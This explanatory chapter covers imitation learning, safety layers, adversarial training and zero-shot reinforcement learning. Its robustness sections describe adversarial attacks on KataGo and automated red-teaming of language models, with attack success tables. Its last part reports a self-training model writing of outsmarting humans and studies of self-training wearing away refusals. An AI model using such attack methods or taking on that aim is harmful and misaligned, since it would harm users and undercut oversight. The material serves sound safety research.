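$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\big[\log D\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\big[\log(1-D)\big]-\lambda H.$$

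The first average is over the learner's steps and the second over the demonstrator's. $H$ measures how varied the learner's actions are, and its weight $\lambda$ can be zero. The discriminator raises this quantity by telling the learner's steps from the demonstrator's, and the learner lowers it by behaving more like the demonstrator. In each round, the learner acts, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and the learner takes a reinforcement learning step to reduce its average $\log D(s,a)$.

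A driver trained by behavioural cloning never practises on the verge, but a GAIL learner strays onto it during training. The expert never drives there, so an ideal discriminator gives $D = 1$ and the learner's cost is $\log 1 = 0$, the highest possible. In the middle of the lane, where the learner and the expert drive equally often, $D$ is 0.5 and the cost is −0.69. The learner can therefore lower its cost by getting back onto the road.

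With an ideal discriminator, the learner matches how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. On nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon's method nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one simpler task.

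Ho and Ermon report that the learner needed about as much practice to get these results as ordinary reinforcement learning from a known reward, so GAIL does nothing to prevent harm during training. GAIL also penalises rare disasters only slightly. If 0.1% of the learner's steps go to something the demonstrator never does, and it otherwise matches the demonstrator, the mismatch that GAIL minimises is only about 0.0007 nats.

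GAIL's reward comes from a discriminator and changes as the learner improves. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and no action scores better than any other. The learner then has no reward to over-optimise, which is an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning. But a real discriminator makes mistakes, and training rewards the learner for any behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's, even if a person would see the difference.

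### Recovering a reward that transfers

A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere is also useless as a reward in a new setting. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built one from which developers can extract a lasting reward. It estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

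where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ is the learner's policy. The part $g$ is meant to be the reward. The part $h$ is there to absorb potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the best behaviour.

A corridor shows why the split matters. The last square gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the last four squares have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. From the square with value 8.1, a step forward has $f = 0.9\times 9 - 8.1 = 0$, and a step back has $f = 0.9\times 7.29 - 8.1 \approx -1.5$. On its own, $f$ mostly records which way the demonstrator went. If the walls are moved so that the route to the goal leads backwards, $f$ will penalise the right move, while $g$ will still reward only being in the last square.

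Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward, apart from a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable effects, and the states are sufficiently connected. Skalse and Abate showed that inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee transfer without further assumptions about the reward, and assuming that it depends only on the state is one of these. This assumption is restrictive because such a reward can't account for someone's objection to being lied to on the way to a good outcome, unless the state includes a record of how the machine got there.

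In one experiment, researchers learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs and retrained it. With the learned state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl, scoring 130, compared with 316 when it was trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned for the undamaged robot scored −59 and didn't move forward. The learned reward transferred, but imperfectly. It also brings back the danger that GAIL avoids, because a machine can maximise it as a fixed objective in situations the demonstrator never encountered.

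### Adding a layer that rules out unsafe actions

Since GAIL barely notices rare disasters, Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, add a separate constraint. Their policy proposes an action, and a *safety layer* replaces it if it isn't in a set of actions known to be safe. An action counts as safe if, after taking it, the machine still has at least one plan that avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do. Formally, its safety cost is

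$$w(s,a)=\min_{\text{own plans}}\;\max_{\text{others' behaviour}}\;\max_{\text{future times}} d,$$

where $d$ is above zero in a collision, and the action is safe if $w\le 0$.

The method can't check every possible steering angle this way, so it checks a sample of actions against a few fallback manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop, and extends each result to nearby actions. If $w$ changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the action, and a sampled action has a safety margin of 2, every action within $2/K$ of it is also safe. Geiger and Straehle prove that $K$ is at most $\alpha\max(1,\beta^T)$, where $\alpha$ limits how fast the collision measure changes, $\beta$ limits how much a small difference can grow in one step, and $T$ is the number of steps considered. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the safe region has a radius of 2. If $\beta$ is instead 1.1 and $T$ is 50, the radius is 0.017, so each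 check certifies only actions very close to the one tested.

Attaching the layer to an ordinary imitator after training takes less computation, but the layer would push the imitator into states it had not encountered in training. Its imitation error could then grow with the square of the length of the run, as in cloning. With the layer in place during training, the error grows only in proportion to the length. On recordings of real highway traffic, the constrained imitator came close to the performance of unconstrained versions of GAIL.

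The worst-case guarantee is much stronger than anything GAIL offers by itself, and it holds even if the demonstrators are unsafe. It depends on a correct model of how the vehicles move, a correct limit on what other drivers might do, and a fallback that works. Someone must also be able to write down $d$, which is feasible for collisions but much harder for an assistant that might give a user harmful advice.

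### An opponent that searches for failures

In robustness training, developers keep the standard of success fixed and let an opponent choose the hardest cases. For a system with parameters $\theta$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta;x')\right].$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the system does on an input. For each ordinary input $x$, the opponent may pick any $x'$ from a set $S(x)$, such as all images that differ from a photograph by a small amount per pixel. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the opponent's choices.

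A system that solved this problem exactly would have a guarantee about its average worst-case loss over the chosen sets, but not about inputs outside them, such as a photograph taken in fog when $S$ contains only small pixel changes. In practice, the system may also fail on inputs inside the sets, because no adversary can try them all. The adversary finds some bad inputs with a particular search method, and training corrects the system on those and on whatever the system treats as similar to them.

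The loss can be wrong too. Robustness training would only make the dumping robot dump dirt more reliably.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program that trains by playing itself faces an opponent from the start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with old, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but couldn't read the network's parameters.

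The first attack caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. When the researchers blocked this attack with a hard-coded rule, the same procedure found another. In the second attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, which an amateur would do easily.

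This "cyclic" attack won over 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% even when it examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacking program took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the program loses to amateurs. Human experts learned to carry out the attack themselves, and it also worked on several other superhuman programs that the attacker had never played.

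*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the cyclic attack to its training. For the second, the researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the usual kind of network. The table gives results for attackers trained against each defence. Search is the number of positions the defender examines per move, and computation is the total used to train the attacker as a share of the total used to train the defender.

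| Defence | Attack | Defender's search | Attacker's computation | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
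| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The last attacker's computation looks large because the transformer had little training and the attacker's total includes all the training of the original attacker it started from. The extra training it needed was less than the transformer's own training.

The defences worked against the attacks they were trained against. KataGo trained with added positions never lost to the original attacker, and each defender in the nine rounds soon beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. But most of the new attacks used the same idea with a ring of another shape or different stones inside it. A person who can defend against one of these can defend against all of them, whereas the networks had to learn each variant separately. Finding variants was also slow, because training the attackers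 in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. Training KataGo against a different weakness had not revealed this one.

Defence did make some attacks harder. The new cyclic attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the whole family, or that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. The transformer result makes self-play a likely cause of the weakness. A program that plays only against its equal is unlikely to reach many of the odd positions that a bad player creates.

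Recent matches don't show whether the weakness has gone. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). He won by ordinary strong play with a two-stone handicap. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't think during Shin's turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. The following month the champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb", which 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) describes as making messy moves and letting the program follow along. This sounds like the same kind of weakness, but Ke's remark isn't evidence from a test.

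### Attackers and defenders that write text

Language models are a harder case than Go, because an attacker can write anything. In an early experiment in 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained a filter to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, and paid people to find injuries that the filter missed. After the filter had trained on these failures, people still found new ones, but each took about twice as long to find, 26 minutes instead of 13 with a software tool to help them and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it.

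Developers have since automated the attacker. A model rewarded only for successful attacks tends to find a few that work and repeat them. In 2024 Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues added novelty rewards, which rewarded the attacker more for prompts that differed from its earlier ones in wording and meaning. For example, if a familiar prompt succeeds 90% of the time and an unfamiliar one 60%, a novelty bonus of 0.5 raises the unfamiliar prompt's expected reward to 1.1, above the familiar prompt's 0.9. The bonus shrinks as the attacker reuses the prompt, which encourages it to try others. Their attacker found a wider range of failures without becoming less effective, and it drew toxic answers from a model that developers had already trained with human ratings to avoid them.

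Training an attacker to seek novelty is one of the safer uses of curiosity, because the attacker explores by writing text in a test. The range of weaknesses it finds depends on how novelty is measured. Surface appearance can be a poor measure, since two prompts that look different can exploit the same weakness. The Go variants also looked alike to people but were different problems for the network.

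Self-play is another way to keep attacks varied. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between writing attacks and answering them. Because the defender learns to resist attacks that work, the attacker has to keep finding new ones. From 1,000 different starting prompts, an attacker trained alone drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, while the self-play attacker's prompts stayed diverse.

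*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) presents AdvGame, a method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The paper then tests the defender with attacks that adapt to it, the kind of test the Go defences failed. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the open model Qwen.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable prompts, first method (PAIR) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
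| Readable prompts, second method (TAP) | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Optimised strings of text (GCG) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

These improvements are large, especially against readable prompts, which AdvGame was mainly designed to resist. Against optimised strings, AdvGame did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam, and one attack in four still succeeded. Even readable prompts succeeded 7% to 10% of the time, which is a lot if an attacker can keep trying.

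Attack success rates also don't measure how much less useful a defence makes a model. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a defence cuts the success rate from 50% to 10% but makes the model refuse an extra 1% of harmless requests. Per 1,000 requests, it prevents 0.4 harmful answers and refuses about ten more harmless requests, or 25 for every harmful answer prevented. That may be justified if the harmful answers could help someone make a weapon, but not if they are merely rude. Redwood's researchers could make their filter very strict without noticeably worsening the stories, but their rule that nobody gets hurt is easier to apply than most.

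### Reading a low failure rate

If a system passes all 3,000 tests drawn at random from the requests it will receive, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. This is useful evidence about ordinary users, although at ten million requests a day it still allows up to 10,000 daily failures. It is almost no evidence about an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random. After KataGo's developer added positions from the cyclic attack to its training data, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but it lost 65% of games to a retrained one.

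The choice of attacker can change the result as much as the choice of defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended reinforcement learning agents against 432 attackers, which differed only in their training settings. For each defence, it identified the strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 of them, and found little overlap between the six groups. A developer who tuned an attacker against one defence and reused it to test another would therefore tend to overrate the second defence. The paper also recommends reporting the average over the worst results. If an agent scores 100 against 19 attackers and 0 against the twentieth, its overall average is 95, but its average over the worst 5% is 0.

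Failed attacks don't prove that a system has no weaknesses. A behaviour tied to a hidden condition can survive adversarial training because the adversary may never produce that condition.

Tseng and colleagues propose a more informative measure, the least computation anyone would need to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Experiments can only put an upper limit on it, because someone may always find an attack that needs less computation. Against the defender from the nine rounds, the new cyclic attacker was winning over 60% of games after training that would take a single graphics processor about 500 days, with the defender examining 256 positions a move. Training the defender would have taken the same processor more than 28,000 days. A developer who reports that no attacker found a failure should therefore also report how the attackers searched and how much computation they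 used, since the result applies only to attackers of that kind with a similar amount of computation.

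## What happens to the goal when a system is trained for tasks it has not seen?

KataGo's attackers kept finding new positions, but its objective was always to win. Some developers prepare a system for objectives that nobody has chosen yet. Researchers use the term "zero-shot" for several kinds of preparation. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the system trains without a task and receives a reward function only when it is put to use. In zero-shot imitation, it receives a demonstration instead. In zero-shot coordination, it trains on the task but not with the partner it will work with. In a related method, Absolute Zero, a language model creates its own training tasks instead of using ones written by people.

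### A reward that arrives at the moment of use

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning as acting optimally for any reward function given at the time of use, with no further training or planning. One way to attempt this is with *successor features*. Developers choose some features $\phi(s,a)$, and for each policy $\pi$ the system learns how much of each feature to expect:

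$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

Successor features, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, are the feature counts that Abbeel and Ng matched, calculated from every starting state and action. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top\phi$, then the expected return is $w^\top\psi^\pi(s,a)$. To compare its policies under a new reward, the system only has to multiply and add.

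Suppose a delivery robot has learned two policies, each scored on two features, "delivered" and "vase broken". Policy A hurries through a narrow hall and scores (1.0, 0.8). Policy B goes around the hall and is sometimes too late, so it scores (0.9, 0). If the owner rewards only delivery, A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 0.9, so the robot picks A. If the owner also subtracts 1 for a broken vase, A is worth 0.2 and B is still worth 0.9, so the robot picks B, as it would with any penalty above 0.125.

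The robot had information about the vase both times. The risk of a wrong objective has moved from training to use. This makes mistakes easier to correct, since an owner who finds a broken vase can change the request without retraining the robot. But the person writing the request may be a customer in a hurry, and must remember to mention the vase. If the developers left out the "vase broken" feature, users cannot include it in a request.

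### The forward-backward representation

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, have the system learn its own features. They start from the expected number of future visits to each state and action, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^\pi(s_0,a_0,s,a)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid s_0,a_0,\pi).$$

Multiplying these visits by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's return. A full table of visits would be far too large, so the system approximates it with two learned lists of $d$ numbers:

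$$M^{\pi_z}(s_0,a_0,s,a)\approx F(s_0,a_0,z)^\top B(s,a)\,\rho(s,a).$$

The forward list $F$ describes where a policy leads from here, and the backward list $B$ describes how a situation can be reached. The training data contain each state and action with frequency $\rho$. A third list, $z$, stands for a task, and the policy $\pi_z$ always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. When a reward $r$ arrives, the system calculates

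$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big]$$

and follows $\pi_{z_r}$. Under the reward $r$, the return of any policy $\pi_z$ is $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$. For $z=z_r$, that is exactly the quantity the policy maximises at every step. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own returns can't be improved, so it is optimal.

This works for every bounded reward if the approximation is exact. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the average error of $F^\top B$ as an estimate of $M/\rho$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from every starting point, the loss of return is at most $3\varepsilon\lVert r\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $\lVert r\rVert_\infty$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, and $M/\rho$ also averages 100. The bound is therefore useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3, an average error of about a third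 of one per cent.

A user who knows which states to avoid can specify them by taking $B$ for the target and subtracting a multiple of $B$ for each forbidden state. But a list of $d$ numbers can't represent every reward, and Touati and Ollivier note that the system treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. Suppose $B$ records where the robot is but not what it has knocked over. A penalty for broken vases then has an effect only if the breakages in the data happened mostly in particular places. In that case, the robot avoids those places whether or not they contain vases. In their Ms. Pac-Man tests, Touati and Ollivier deliberately trained $B$ on the player's position alone, which makes learning easier but limits requests to rewards that depend only on position.

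The designer's choices during training still matter. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free" because the system needs task lists $z$ to practise on during training, and the designer has to choose them.

### No room for doubt about the request

Once the request arrives, the system has a fixed objective. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that the framework assumes the reward is fully known at that point. If the request could refer to several rewards, the system maximises their average.

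Suppose there is a 90% chance that the owner doesn't mind if the vase breaks and a 10% chance that breaking it carries a penalty of 1. The average penalty is 0.1, so policy A has an expected reward of 0.92 and the robot picks it over B. If the robot could ask first, it would choose the policy that suited the owner's answer and get 0.99 on average. A robot in an assistance game would ask if asking reduced its reward by less than 0.07. The zero-shot robot has no reason to ask, because it trained only on tasks with known rewards.

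The robot's training may make it less resistant to correction in one respect. The forward list predicts what happens if the robot follows the same policy forever, so the robot doesn't consider that its request might later change. It may still consider shutdown if the training data show robots being switched off and receiving no reward afterwards.

### A humanoid that takes requests

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) at Meta combined the forward-backward method with adversarial imitation to train a simulated humanoid called Meta Motivo. A discriminator compared the humanoid's movements with 8,902 recordings of people, about 29 hours in total, and the policy maximised the usual $F^\top z$ plus a reward for moving like the people in the recordings.

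They then gave it 45 reward functions it had not trained on. It earned 61% as much reward as TD3, a standard algorithm they retrained from scratch for each function. A larger version reached 72%. Working out what to do and carrying it out took about 12 seconds.

Fifty people also compared video clips of the two systems. On the reward tasks, they judged both systems to succeed about equally often, but they found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in only 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, and TD3 earned rewards with movements that looked less human. The recordings supplied part of what the request left out, which is an encouraging result for the problem of incomplete objectives. But the recordings covered only styles of movement. Meta Motivo senses only its own body, so neither the recordings nor a request could make it avoid knocking over a vase.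 It also did badly on movements unlike those in the recordings, such as movements on the ground.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies this kind of model to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. It varies the physics of the simulation during training so that the skills carry over to the robot, and it adds some fixed rewards. These rewards therefore shape what the robot does, along with the user's request.

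Training on recordings alone is harder. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) found that existing methods overestimate the value of actions missing from small or narrow datasets. As with a learned reward, the policy then favours the overrated actions, which may be dangerous ones that people avoided. To correct this, the paper lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions. This raised overall performance on poor data, sometimes above that of a system trained for the specific task, and did not reduce performance on large, varied datasets.

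*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the same weakness in forward-backward training. The training is difficult partly because $F$ has to predict the results of policies that $F$ itself defines. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a version that predicts only the results of the recorded behaviour, then uses those predictions to derive a better policy.

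### Limits that arrive with the request

A user can also supply a safety limit at the moment of use. The usual formulation asks for the highest expected return subject to a budget $b$ for expected costs:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma_c^t c_t\Big]\le b.$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a budget for the average cost doesn't make any individual run safe. A robot with a budget of 0.1 broken vases per delivery can break one on every tenth delivery and stay within its budget.

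*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a problem with training one model for many cost budgets. A common approach is to tell the model the return and cost of each recorded run and train it to reproduce runs that match. The model then treats the budget as a target. If asked for at most two collisions, it may aim for two, even if it could do the job with none. The paper adds a penalty on cost during training to make the model treat return and cost differently.

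*CORMA* (2026) tests policies on combinations of budgets that were absent from training. Ranking the systems by reward alone would put first one that averaged 85.2 out of 100 but exceeded its budget limits on all nine tasks, by 85% on average. On one task, that system scored 86.7 and exceeded its limit by 65%, while CORMA's own method scored 72.0 and stayed 3% under the limit.

### Reading a demonstration as the pursuit of a goal

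Showing a machine what to do can be easier than writing a reward. A forward-backward model can imitate a single demonstration by averaging $B$ over the states the demonstrator visited and using the average as $z$. This treats the time spent in a state as a measure of its value. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, object that a person who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding doesn't value the flight twice as much as the wedding. They prove that a forward-backward model can have the best policy for every reward and still choose the wrong policy when it imitates a demonstrator.

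Their own method assumes that the demonstrator is trying to reach a goal, which can be any state of the world. During training, the machine repeatedly picks a state that it has seldom visited and practises getting there. It also trains a network to guess the goal from the behaviour, using its own runs, whose goals it knows. Given a demonstration $\tau$, the network estimates the probability of each goal $g$:

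$$P(g\mid\tau)\ \propto\ P(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)-\log Z_g\Big).$$

The reward $r_g$ measures progress towards $g$, and $Z_g$ is large if many possible runs would score well for that goal. Suppose the wedding guest's trip scores 6 for the goal of being on a plane and 3 for the goal of being at the wedding. If most trips include a lot of flying, $\log Z_g$ might be 6.5 for the plane and 1 for the wedding. Subtracting these from the scores gives −0.5 and 2. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the wedding is now about 12 times as probable as the plane. The machine can then use the policy it has already practised for getting to the wedding.

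In simulated tasks such as moving a robot arm or a four-legged robot, this method imitated experts better than the forward-backward model did. Once Wantlin and colleagues included velocity and height in the possible goals, it was also better at imitating experts trained to run at a certain speed or jump to a certain height. The comparison may be unfair to the forward-backward model, which usually learns from a large dataset but here had to explore for itself.

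Even a correctly inferred goal leaves out how the demonstrator chose to reach it. Suppose a driver slows down outside a school on the way to a car park. The parked car looks the same however fast it was driven, so a machine that infers only the destination may pass the school at full speed. Cloning would have trained the machine to copy the slowing down. The proof that the method infers the right goal also assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal at reaching a goal. This is similar to the assumptions that Skalse and Abate found fragile in reward inference.

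### Partners who have never met

An agent can know its task perfectly and still fail because its partner follows different conventions. Developers often train cooperative agents by *self-play*, in which the agents practise together and share a score. The agents can then develop conventions that other partners don't share. In the card game Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes agents that might use the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card.

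*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of the first nine levers scores 1.0, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. Agents that train together agree on one of the nine and score 1.0 every time, but another pair may agree on a different one because nothing distinguishes the nine. Strangers who choose among the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If they both choose the tenth lever, they score 0.9.

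Other-play finds this answer by training an agent with a partner whose view of the game has been shuffled. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of relabellings that leave the rules unchanged, such as swapping two levers that pay the same, and let $J$ be the expected return of two policies playing together. Other-play looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\Sigma}\Big[J\big(\pi^1,\sigma(\pi^2)\big)\Big],$$

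where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy. A convention about the third lever fails when the partner's levers change places, but the 0.9 lever always stays where it is.

The rules of Hanabi treat all five colours alike, so Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours. They tested each agent with its training partner and with agents trained separately by the same method. The maximum score is 25.

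| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The difference does not show up in scores with training partners. In one failed pair of self-play agents, one agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

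Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives, which ends the game, in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with separately trained copies that differed only in their random starting points, so its results with other machines were a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

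This matters for safety because people correct machines by giving them signals. If a warehouse robot has learned with other robots that a raised arm means "carry on", it will keep going when a worker raises an arm to stop it. The robot could share her goal exactly and still hurt someone. She can't prepare for the problem by watching the robots work together, since they will look perfectly coordinated.

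Other-play can remove useful conventions too. People already agree that red means stop, but an agent that trained with shuffled colours would learn to ignore that convention. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it doesn't remove every private convention. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

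Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding symmetries is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each learning to play well with the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive results, including when the agents played with a program that imitates human players. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) extends this kind of test to language models.

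### A model that sets its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed human-written tasks from the reasoning stage of a language model's training. The same model alternates between proposing problems and solving them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out one of the three from the other two. A computer runs the program to check the answer.

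The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts at its problem that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the solver attempts a problem eight times, the problem earns 0.875 if one attempt is correct, 0.125 if seven are, and nothing if all or none are. Invalid problems and badly formatted or wrong answers incur penalties.

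The proposer is supposed to find problems at the edge of what the model can do, but its reward doesn't measure learning directly. Suppose it writes a program that scrambles its input and outputs a digit from 0 to 7. A solver that can only guess is right one time in eight, which gives the proposer an average reward of about 0.53. A useful problem that the solver gets right half the time gives it slightly less, about 0.50. This is the noisy television problem again, and the researchers' check that a program gives the same output when run twice doesn't catch it.

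Training nevertheless raised the average programming and mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems selected by people scored 1.8 points lower. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, because the starting model had already learned from a great deal of human writing. Training the proposer made only a small difference. A related model averaged 46.8 when the researchers trained both the proposer and the solver, and 45.4 when they trained only the solver.

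Zhao and colleagues also reported what they called an "uh-oh moment". While designing a Python function whose output would be hard to work out, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several similarly worrying passages and concluded that the method still needs human oversight. A few strange sentences from a small model are weak evidence that it has a goal, particularly as it was describing the aim of the puzzle it was writing. Later studies measured how models behaved instead of relying on such passages.

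*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four Absolute Zero models before and after self-training on HarmBench, which measures how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen, which measures how often it refuses to write harmful code.

| Model | Safe responses on HarmBench | Refusals on RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | – |
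| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Two other tests showed falls of 3 to 12 percentage points. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. These models had no thorough safety training beforehand, so the results don't show what would happen to a commercial assistant.

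In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training with Absolute Zero or a similar method, the models refused only about 70% to 75%.

Neither result requires the models to have acquired a harmful goal. The programming problems used for practice never reward a refusal, so training wears away this good habit as it changes the parameters. Cohen and Hutter relied on much the same process when they argued that training would wear away a hidden subagent that doesn't help with prediction.

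Self-improving systems can lose such habits even when their parameters stay fixed. Shao and colleagues gave a large coding model notes on strategies that had worked in its earlier tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a limited amount of human guidance, in a method called R-Few, to keep self-training from drifting or becoming repetitive. Liu and colleagues instead identify the features inside the model that cause it to refuse, fewer than 2% of the total, and penalise changes to them during training. They report that this preserved safety better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability. They also proved that if the penalised change is at most $\varepsilon$, the average probability of refusing changes by at most $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, where the constant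 $C$ depends on the model. But they identify these features only once, before self-training starts, using harmful requests people have already thought of. If the model then learns to do something new and dangerous, there may be no existing refusal of it for the penalty to preserve.
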